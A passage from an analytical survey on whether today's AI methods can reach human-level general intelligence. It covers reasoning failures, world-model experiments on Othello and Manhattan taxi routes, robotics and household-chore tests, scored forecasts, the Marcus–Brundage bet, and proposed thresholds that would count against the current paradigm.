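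If practice in mathematics and programming made models better at everything, developers would not need good rewards for management or design. The clearest experiment on this is in Maggie Huan and colleagues' *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating worked solutions. Reinforcement learning improved its reasoning in other subjects and did little damage to its other abilities, such as answering questions in conversation. Imitation often made those other abilities worse.

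The training method matters, and reinforcement learning transfers to some extent, as it did to Beam's web browsing. But most of the other tests in these experiments also had known answers. A more informative test would be to train a model only on checkable tasks, then ask experts to judge its designs or business plans without knowing who made them.

Trends in released models give weaker evidence in both directions. On WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, Epoch AI did not find the acceleration it had seen on its programming and mathematics metrics, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on that setup. However, Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index, which includes a lot of design work. The scores alone can't show whether this was transfer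 or whether Anthropic trained the model on similar projects with rubrics and model judges.

Ease of checking also doesn't explain everything that models do well or badly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. Such code can usually be tested. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, another LessWrong post, searched records of METR's tests for simple properties that would predict which tasks agents do well, and found little. The author attributes this mostly to limitations in the data and method, so checkability could still be one cause among several.

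### Which reasoning failures remain?

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, collect many cases in which models fail at things people find easy. They call some of these failures "fundamental", meaning that they usually come from the architecture itself and affect many kinds of task. Others are limited to one field, or appear only when someone changes the wording slightly. Much of the evidence concerns older models such as GPT-4 and o1-mini, and results from 2026 change the picture:

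| Failure | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of information in a long input | GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a retrieval test with eight target passages | Mostly fixed on tests |
| Inferring a rule from limited experience | Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 | Fixed in small, closed games |
| Classic tests of what another person believes | GPT-4 struggled, but o1-mini solved many | Mostly fixed in the standard form |
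| Keeping to an old pattern after conditions change | Agents in *Continual Learning Bench* often kept incorrect early beliefs despite feedback | Persisted in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| Changing an answer because of the order or wording of a question | Needs retesting on the newest models | Unknown |
| Inconsistent moral judgements | Needs retesting on the newest models | Unknown |

The review lists memory and abstract reasoning among models' fundamental failures. Models improved greatly at both within about two years, probably without a new architecture, so a failure that seems to come from the architecture may only reflect a lack of training or a poor harness. Sensitivity to order is more likely to last. The review attributes it partly to the rule that each token can draw only on earlier ones, which today's models still follow. A model that reasons before answering can go back over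 the options, but it may not give them equal attention.

People share some of these failures. They give different answers when a question is reworded, and the first number they hear influences their estimates. Song and colleagues suggest that models pick up such biases partly from human writing, and that training on human ratings can amplify them. These biases are flaws, but a model that had the same ones as people would not be less human-level because of them.

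### Can an uneven system be human-level?

Suppose a job has ten parts, all of which have to go right, and a model succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the tenth 20% of the time. Its average success rate on the parts is 91%, but it completes the whole job only 18% of the time. If a person takes over the tenth part, and each part takes equally long, one person can do the work of ten. A system with uneven skills can therefore transform an industry even if it can't do most of the industry's jobs on its own.

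People's skills are uneven too. Few of the freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index could have drawn an architect's floor plan, composed music and built a web game. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% across 23 kinds of work, probably more than any one of those freelancers could manage without further training. A model with uneven skills could still count as human-level if the term means matching one person's range, but 41.3% is well short if it means matching a professional in every field.

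The definition of AGI as a system that can do, *or learn to do*, the range of people's cognitive work falls between these. It allows a gap that the system could close with practice, as a good animator could learn to draw floor plans. Weak judgement is a more serious gap, because practice helps only if the learner can tell good attempts from bad ones. A person learning design usually develops taste along with technique, from a few teachers and a modest number of examples. A model that can't yet judge a design needs someone else to supply the reward, and nobody can supply it for the partner's decision about the bakery chain until years later.

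## Whether human level requires skill in the physical world

Models do freelance projects, proofs and office tests entirely through a computer. People also cook, drive, nurse and mend boilers, and no AI system of late 2026 can do anything like the full range of that work. Whether this counts against a claim to human-level AGI depends on two questions that people often confuse: whether "human level" includes physical work, and whether a system needs physical experience to think well about anything else. Someone could exclude physical work from the definition and still believe that a model that has never handled an object will lack common sense.

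### Definitions with and without a body

Hendrycks and colleagues leave all physical skill out of their definition of AGI, while the coffee test requires a body. OpenAI's charter is harder to place because it refers to "most economically valuable work". Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. A system that did all of those jobs and no others would fall just short of "most" by wages. It would probably cross that threshold if it also did the paperwork of nurses and builders, so OpenAI's definition seems to require little or no physical skill.

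Many jobs also combine cognitive and physical work. Finding out why a boiler keeps cutting out is cognitive, while replacing a faulty valve is mostly manual. Testers could isolate the cognitive part by having a model instruct an untrained person with steady hands. Passing would be good evidence that the model has a heating engineer's knowledge, even if no robot could do the job.

### A board learned from lists of moves

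Proponents of the embodiment argument claim that thinking needs physical experience. They start from the fact that words refer to things, and argue that a system trained only on words learns which words go together but has no model of the world they describe. Researchers have tested a version of this claim on small networks, using artificial worlds simple enough to know in every detail.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, players place black and white discs on a 64-square grid and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose. The network received only lists of the squares played, such as "D6", and never saw the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory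 can't explain this, because the error rate on the full test was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts whether each square is black, white or empty from the transformer's activations (the numbers passing through its layers). At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on a transformer with random weights. A simpler, linear probe did badly, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white.

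A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations:

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here *x* is a vector of activations, *p*(*x*) is the board the probe reads from it, *B*′ is the same board with one square changed, and *L* measures the mismatch between *p*(*x*) and *B*′. Repeating this step with a small α changes *x* until the probe reads *B*′. The transformer's predictions then shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using the board to predict moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

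### Good routes from a bad map

Making legal moves in a game can be weak evidence of a world model. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue for harder tests.

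Their own test used Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a taxi's origin and destination, followed by its turns ("N", "NW", "E" and so on). One transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks through the streets. The first found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

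If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal from there, so a network with a coherent map should treat them alike. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. When the researchers rebuilt a street map from the random-walk network's routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

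They also forced the networks off course by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found a good map after all. They could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to another intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn from there. The network also represented the direction of the destination.

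Thousands of intersections shared a few hundred dimensions of the network's activations, so their signals interfered. On long rides that were still far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakened, and the network sometimes acted as if it were somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal raised success on a severe detour test from 63% to 72%. The incoherent map that Vafa and colleagues drew was therefore partly the result of the network losing track of its position on a good map.

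The same method, however, could reliably read only 12.7% of the intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, so that network really did lack a good map. Efficient routes use only a small part of what the streets allow, and a network can predict them well without learning the rest. The training goal matters too. Training a smaller network on random walks to also predict its own next internal state raised the share of recoverable streets from 82% to 95%, which modestly supports LeCun's preference for predicting representations, as in JEPA.

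Evidence from language models is similarly mixed. In 2024 GPT-4 solved all of Vafa and colleagues' seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others in which language models formed a representation of a new situation but sometimes failed to use it. GPT-6 Astra did better on ARC-AGI-3, where it kept symbolic notes on each game's rules, but outsiders can't probe its activations as they probed the taxi network's.

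These experiments refute the strong claim that predicting sequences can't produce a world model, but they don't show that text contains enough information to model the physical world. Lists of moves completely determine the rules of Othello, whereas people rarely write down how a wet towel sags when someone lifts it by one corner. But people with bodies wrote most of the text, so a model may learn from it much of what their experience taught them. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also show that a system without a body can do at least one very demanding kind of thinking.

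### How robot models work

The leading robot models rely heavily on methods from language models. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", and outputs movements. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), developers typically train such models on recorded demonstrations, each with images, actions and an instruction. The simplest form of this training uses the same loss as language-model pretraining, with the demonstrator's actions in place of words.

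Robots also have to react faster than a large model can produce outputs, so developers often split the work. New Equipment Digest's *Helix* describes the original Helix, from the California company Figure, in which a slower part interpreted the scene and the instruction while a faster one sent commands to the upper body 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a version with a third layer for whole-body control, which the company trained entirely in simulation.

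World-action models, a newer family, predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Flex-π* that their model did up to two to six times as well as the strongest alternatives on real-world tasks for two-armed robots.

The amount of demonstration a robot needs to learn a new task has fallen quickly. GEN-1, released by the company Generalist in April 2026, learned from more than 500,000 hours of physical interaction and then needed about an hour of robot data per task, according to Remix Reality (2026). It succeeded up to 99% of the time on some simple tasks. Its successor, GEN-1.5, can learn a task from a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks learned this way, such as twisting the lid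 off a jar. With five minutes of data per task and ten small updates to the weights, the average was 83%.

Generalist calls these tasks simple and short. A few seconds of video can't teach a robot how to grip, so the demonstration mostly determines which existing skills the model uses. The model can still adapt those skills. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. The robot swept with a banana when given one instead of the brush, and when given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

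### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass, and that any safety intervention by a person counted as failure.

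Figure calls the test "zero-shot" because the homes and objects were new to the robots, though they had already practised all three chores elsewhere. An otherwise identical model with the same practice, but no pretraining on Index, succeeded 9% of the time. Index is Figure's large collection of recordings of people doing ordinary activities. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of it, so the gain from pretraining came mostly from recordings of people doing other things.

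极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that other roboticists dispute Figure's reading and say the model doesn't generalise at all. That seems too harsh given the 9% baseline, but three chores are a narrow basis for claims about housework. A success rate of 56% is also low for a robot left to work unattended. If each chore succeeded 56% of the time independently, a robot would finish all three on about 18% of visits. It would be slow too, since folding four towels took more than five minutes in the footage described by 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

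Smaller changes can also defeat a robot. *H-VLA* (2026) introduces a model that plans a few key movements before filling in the rest, and compares it on a two-armed robot with π0, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence:

| Conditions | π0 | H-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 83% | 93% |
| Objects in new positions | 31% | 83% |
| New scenes or objects | 44% | 66% |

π0 dates from 2024, and its makers have since gone further. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that a later model, π0.7, folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms after seeing folding demonstrated only on much smaller ones. But the service that the company opened to developers in October still has customers upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

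Factories are easier for robots than homes because the layout and the parts stay the same. Sacra reports that Figure's earlier robots helped build more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars, and that 40 of the newer model now work at the same plant. But a robot that does one job in one place is closer to ordinary industrial automation than to a general worker.

### What a learner driver shows

Self-driving cars are the most successful robots to rely on machine learning, and they seem to need far more practice than people. A writer for Transformer qualified for a driving test in Florida after 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, about 130,000 times as far, plus billions of miles in simulation.

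The ratio overstates the difference in learning, because Waymo didn't need all those miles to learn to drive. Many of them are simply what its taxis covered once they could. They also serve as evidence of safety. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher than *r* deaths per mile, a company needs about

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r

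miles without a death, or 300 million. A teenager who passes the test has shown nothing of the kind, and society accepts the risk.

The teenager doesn't start from nothing either. A 16-year-old has spent about 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. The 50 hours of driving are more like fine-tuning, so it is fairer to compare them with the demonstrations a pretrained robot needs for a new task. GEN-1 needs about an hour of these, though for much simpler tasks than driving. It was also pretrained on five or six times as many hours as the teenager has been awake.

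### Practising in generated worlds

If real practice is slow and expensive, robots might practise in worlds that another model makes up. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that a person or an AI agent can move around in. Like other interactive video models, it repeatedly predicts the next image from the earlier ones and the latest action:

xₜ₊₁ ~ p(x | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ)

No underlying program tracks the objects or the laws of motion, so the world is only as consistent as the model's predictions. The publication Transformer reports that agents can stay in a Genie 3 world for only a few minutes and can do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, which makes a similar model, says such systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is". Oliver Cameron, who runs another company in the field, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2.

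Simulated practice can transfer to real machines. Figure trained the whole-body layer of Helix 02 in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, then used it directly on real robots. Its engineers randomly varied the simulation's properties so that the controller would learn to handle a wide range of conditions, probably including the real ones. But that was a conventional simulator, with physics programmed by people. In a world generated by a model, an agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, such as a door that opens when the agent walks into its hinges. Genie 3 also outputs only images, which give no direct measurement of weight or grip, and folding a towel depends on both.

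Dreamer 4 learned to mine diamonds by practicing inside a learned model of Minecraft, but it was also tested in Minecraft. Developers of self-driving cars use generated scenes alongside huge amounts of real driving, so it is hard to tell how much the scenes contribute. Neither case shows that practice in something like Genie 3 would make a robot better at housework.

### A basic gap, or too little data?

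LeCun has long used such comparisons to argue that AI lacks something basic. He points out that language models pass professional exams, while a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher without being taught, and a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. In his view, people and animals have a model of the physical world that lets them predict the results of actions they have never tried. He thinks that training on more text won't give AI such a model, and that the lack of one shows in robotics.

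Part of the example is out of date. According to Sacra, Figure's Helix 02 can load a dishwasher for four minutes without human help. But Figure trained it with data from the place where it would work, which the child doesn't need.

The usual reply is that robotics has lacked data and good hardware, not a new principle. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but no comparable store of physical actions existed. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes a trap in which nobody buys robots until they are useful, and they don't become useful until enough people use them to produce data. Cars avoided this trap because people wanted them long before cars could drive themselves. Robot companies are now paying for data. Koetsier's *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (2026) reports that Figure has committed a billion dollars to paying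 people to film their chores.

Figure's results so far support this reply. The rise from 9% to 56% came from more data alone. Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, with up to eight times as much data, and accurately predicted the largest model's error from the smaller ones. However, like a language model's scaling law, the curve can be used to forecast prediction error but not how well a robot will complete chores.

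Hardware explains fewer of these failures than the model does. Sacra notes that wrist and forearm electronics caused enough trouble in the car plant for Figure to redesign them, and better parts would make robots faster and more durable. But when a person steers a robot through a chore to record a demonstration, that shows the robot's hands can do it, so if the same robot then fails on its own, the fault is usually in the model.

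Data is no longer scarce by human standards, either. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or 50,000 hours a day. Every two days it adds as many hours as a teenager has spent awake, yet its robots still fail at nearly half their chores. This favours LeCun's view that the learning method is inefficient, although the comparison isn't quite fair. The teenager chose what to touch, felt the result and tried again, while the recordings show other people's hands and contain no feedback on the robot's own mistakes. A better method might close the gap, but so might recordings with more touch and more failure.

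Even if LeCun is right about robots, the weakness might be limited to physical skill. People born with severe physical disabilities learn to reason as well as anyone else, although they still see, hear and affect what happens around them. The weakness matters more to a purely cognitive definition of AGI if it comes from slow learning, because a model that needs thousands of examples to learn to handle a bedsheet may also need more examples than one firm's books contain to learn an accountant's judgement.

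## What would count against the current paradigm

Optimists and sceptics have both made predictions about AI with specific dates, many of which have passed. The record shows which kinds of claim each side tends to get wrong, and therefore which observations would fairly test the current paradigm.

### Predictions that have come due

The table draws on Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which collected predictions by researchers, executives and commentators and scored those about 2025. The first four verdicts are Taylor's, and the rest are based on events in 2026.

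| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single person in 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | Wrong, though an OpenAI model solved one in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months | Wrong in the sense that matters |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No single system does more than four of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks by the end of 2025 | Right |
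| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 | Right, at a 50% success rate |
| Kevin Roose, 2025 | A company claims to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 | Right |
| Ryan Greenblatt, 2025 | Time horizons double about every 170 days | Too cautious so far (METR's latest figure is about 110 days) |
| David Patterson, 2025 | "Zero chance" that AI can't do all jobs by the end of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |

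Taylor found that most of the scored predictions overestimated AI, but points to a selection effect, since people who make striking short-term predictions usually expect striking progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has the same bias, because it tracks the loudest public claims. By August it had settled five of its 12 forecasts. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, outsmart any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year.

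Optimists have therefore made poor predictions about jobs and general intelligence, while sceptics have made poor predictions about tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt gave three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not independently write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt conceded in August 2026, before any AI had met the condition, because Astra's new results made it seem close. ARC Prize expected AI to need far more exploration than people to finish its games, and that prediction failed even faster.

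Litt's explanation in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* shows why an apparent weakness in models may not be decisive. Litt had correctly noticed that models lacked skills mathematicians use. They still lack many of those skills, but they are so strong in other respects that they can often do without them. But Litt had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which has turned out to be false.

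Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a more careful set of forecasts. In January the author gave five predictions a probability of about 80% and five harder ones about 20%. By mid-August AI had clearly met two, finishing Pokémon games and solving the hardest Olympiad problem. It had arguably met two more, making a simple visual novel and writing a publishable mathematics paper. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. The probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly. The author's estimate that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted therefore depends on counting the two arguable successes, since without them AI would be behind schedule. The author chose tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

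Marcus has a better record than most sceptics. In 2024 he predicted that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, as he recalls in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). Astra's large gains in mathematics and small ones in medicinal chemistry fit that prediction. Sceptics of AI as a business have done worse. The commentator Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* shows that Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, though this growth is not evidence about what a transformer can learn.

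Some claims are too vague to score. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman as writing that systems which "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and no later event could contradict that. Mustafa Suleyman's prediction of AI that acts over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026 has a date but no usable way to measure whether it came true. Steven Byrnes expects the next paradigm in "probably 5 to 25 years". That range reflects the uncertainty, but unless the paradigm arrives within five years, nobody can call the prediction wrong until 2050.

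People on both sides also change their tests afterwards. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) regards this as the missed 2024 prediction with a new date. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains that sceptics who would once have taken a solved Millennium problem as an alarm now name some other feat. Writing down a threshold in advance makes it harder to move the date or replace the test.

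### What researchers expected in 2025

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey on whether the current paradigm is enough to produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to do so, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the choice of respondents matters more, since The Decoder reports that 67% were academics and 53% came from North America.

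Respondents could answer "unlikely" because they expect AGI to need one modest addition or because they think language models are a dead end. The 76% therefore can't all be counted as support for a different foundation or for a long wait.

Some of the reasons behind the result have held up better than others. The accompanying AAAI panel said that AI systems struggled with long-term planning and could not learn continuously. Time horizons have since risen from about an hour to 27 hours, but continual learning is still missing. Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, wanted to combine networks with explicit rules. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, her example is a symbolic component that checks a language model's answer. Proof checkers and software tests now do this for agents every day, so the current paradigm already includes at least part of what Rossi proposed.

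A later expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, forecast AI's effects rather than its design. It expected AI-assisted work to grow from 2% to 18% of working hours by 2030, according to Taylor's collection. Neither survey shows what researchers think after the mathematical proofs of 2026, and the AAAI result is best read as a record of opinion in early 2025.

### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

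Dwarkesh Patel used to argue prominently for longer timelines. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Part of the evidence is how much the laboratories already use AI. Over the summer, the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 a day. Anthropic says Claude "leads" over 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Use can grow faster than the benefit, but METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the benefit is real.

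Patel mainly argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that models are good at. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that we have little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI labs rarely need new theory; they need changes that make training more efficient or models more capable, and experiments can measure both. He cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by persistently combining ideas already available.

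This argument is good for improvements that show up in a short experiment, but weaker for continual learning, where the benefit might take months to appear. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that models' poor ability to learn limits their productivity, and he rejects the idea that GPT-6 could simply automate all white-collar work. The forecast also doesn't require today's design to reach human level, because automated researchers might replace that design.

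Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They disagree mainly about whether better software alone can keep accelerating research when the supply of chips and real data is roughly fixed. Suppose the first doubling of research efficiency takes six months and doubles the speed of research. If each doubling is 1.5 times as hard as the last, the second takes 4.5 months, later ones are quicker still, and ten take about 23 months. If each is 2.5 times as hard as the last, the doublings get slower, and ten take almost 17 years. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident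 of the fast case.

Waiting until 2029 will not settle this by itself. Someone who found both forecasters equally credible, and saw no explosion by then, should become only about 62% confident in Erdil's view:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

Erdil's predictions for 2027 can be checked sooner. They include AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If these predictions fail, progress will have been slower than even a relatively cautious forecaster expected.

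### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on a stricter test on 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage bets that AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
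| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000, so Brundage needs to be about 91% confident of winning for the odds to be fair. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

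In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that, as of 3 September 2026, he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025. A panel of judges decides the bet, so neither assessment is binding.

Several tasks look closer than a count of zero suggests. AI has put very long proofs into checkable form, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the agreed test requires converting 20 papers from different fields with no failures, and a system with a 97% chance of success on each paper would pass only 54% of the time. Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, but in August agents were still far below top players at the commercial game Slay the Spire. For discoveries, the bet allows "little or no human involvement". The Riemann proof would probably fail that condition, since Marcus reports that Alpöge guided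 the work for months, with help from Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years.

The bet is a better test of whether the current paradigm succeeds than of whether it fails. To win, Brundage needs AI to complete at least two of the four tasks that require work at the highest level, so he would lose if AI were only as good as an ordinary professional. His losing would therefore not show that the current paradigm can't reach human level. The tasks also leave out physical work and don't test whether an agent improves over months in one job.

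### Five observations that would count against it

An observation counts against the paradigm if it would be more likely in a world where the paradigm stalls than in one where it succeeds. Most single results don't meet this standard because they can also be explained without assuming that the paradigm will stall.

| Observation | Measure | Proposed threshold (this reference's own) | Latest reading | Innocent explanation |
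|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons slow down despite more computing | METR's 50% time horizon | Doubling takes over 12 months for two years, while computing for the largest training runs at least triples each year | About 3.6 months | Too few long tasks, or the best models stay internal |
| Reinforcement learning stops paying | Success on unseen tasks as training computation rises | Ten times the computation removes less than a tenth of failures, for three developers with different recipes | No plateau for Beam or Muse Spark; one of two extended runs by Cheng and colleagues began to level off | A flawed recipe or unsuitable tasks |
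| High scores without matching automation | Remote Labor Index, compared with the share of similar paid projects that clients accept from AI without human rework | Index above 90% for two years, with the share still below 10% | 41.3% on the index, so the two years have not started | Liability, regulation or slow adoption |
| No growing expertise | Gain over the same agent without its history, in one job | Gain after six months no greater than after one week, for the best systems of three developers | Up to 25.4% over tens of problems, with no reading over months | Poor notes, or privacy rules that stop the agent keeping them |
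| A rival wins at equal computing | Scores on a broad set of tasks | The rival needs a tenth of the training computation at two scales at least tenfold apart, and a second team repeats the result | No general-purpose rival; V-JEPA 2-AC has an advantage in narrow robot tasks | Better data, or a badly tuned comparison |

The condition about computing in the first row matters because a shortage of chips could slow progress even if the design were sound. The first two rows also overlap, because reinforcement learning has driven much of the growth in time horizons. If both flattened together, that would be weaker evidence than two independent results.

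Evidence from real work is the most ambiguous. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a Stanford finding that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell 19% relative to other occupations, while radiologists, whose replacement was a famous early prediction, still have their jobs. Marcus cites San Francisco Fed estimates that show no boom in American productivity. Slow adoption would explain the weak productivity figures, and so would agents that can't yet do whole jobs. The threshold therefore requires very high scores on realistic projects, because below that level the agents' own failures are enough to explain the figures.

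Failures on long, realistic tasks also need a human comparison. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) describes a test of eight AI systems over a simulated Premier League season, in which models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money. Most people who bet on football lose money too, since bookmakers build a profit into the odds. The result would count more against the current paradigm if skilled people given the same statistics had made a profit.

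The missing measurement would be most valuable for expertise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test learning from experience, and concluded in July that AI struggles with it. But a board game is much shorter than a job. An accounting firm could run a better test by having two identical agents close the same set of books, one with six months of its own notes and corrections and the other with none.

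### If a hybrid reached human level

The first human-level system could let both supporters and critics of the current paradigm claim to have been right. Suppose it has 100 layers, five with full attention and 95 with linear attention. It starts with ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning, works inside a harness, and updates its weights every night from the day's experience.

Under the definition used so far, the small number of attention layers would not put the system outside the paradigm, so whether the paradigm had succeeded would depend on the nightly updates. If they continued the original training, the paradigm would have succeeded with an extension. If they needed a new learning rule, the paradigm would have been insufficient, although the system would still use most of its parts.

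Engineers could find out which change mattered by removing one at a time. If the full system completed 90% of a year's assignments, a version with ordinary attention 88%, and a version with frozen weights 55%, then the new attention layers would mostly save money, and the weight updates would be the missing idea. This would support Hassabis's suspicion that the present components need an addition. It would count against Silver's plan to do without pretraining, unless a system built that way later did equally well.

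The family tree in Astral Codex Ten leads to a similar conclusion. The hybrid would share every listed ancestor with today's models, including inference-time reasoning, so it would be a close relative even with a new learning rule.

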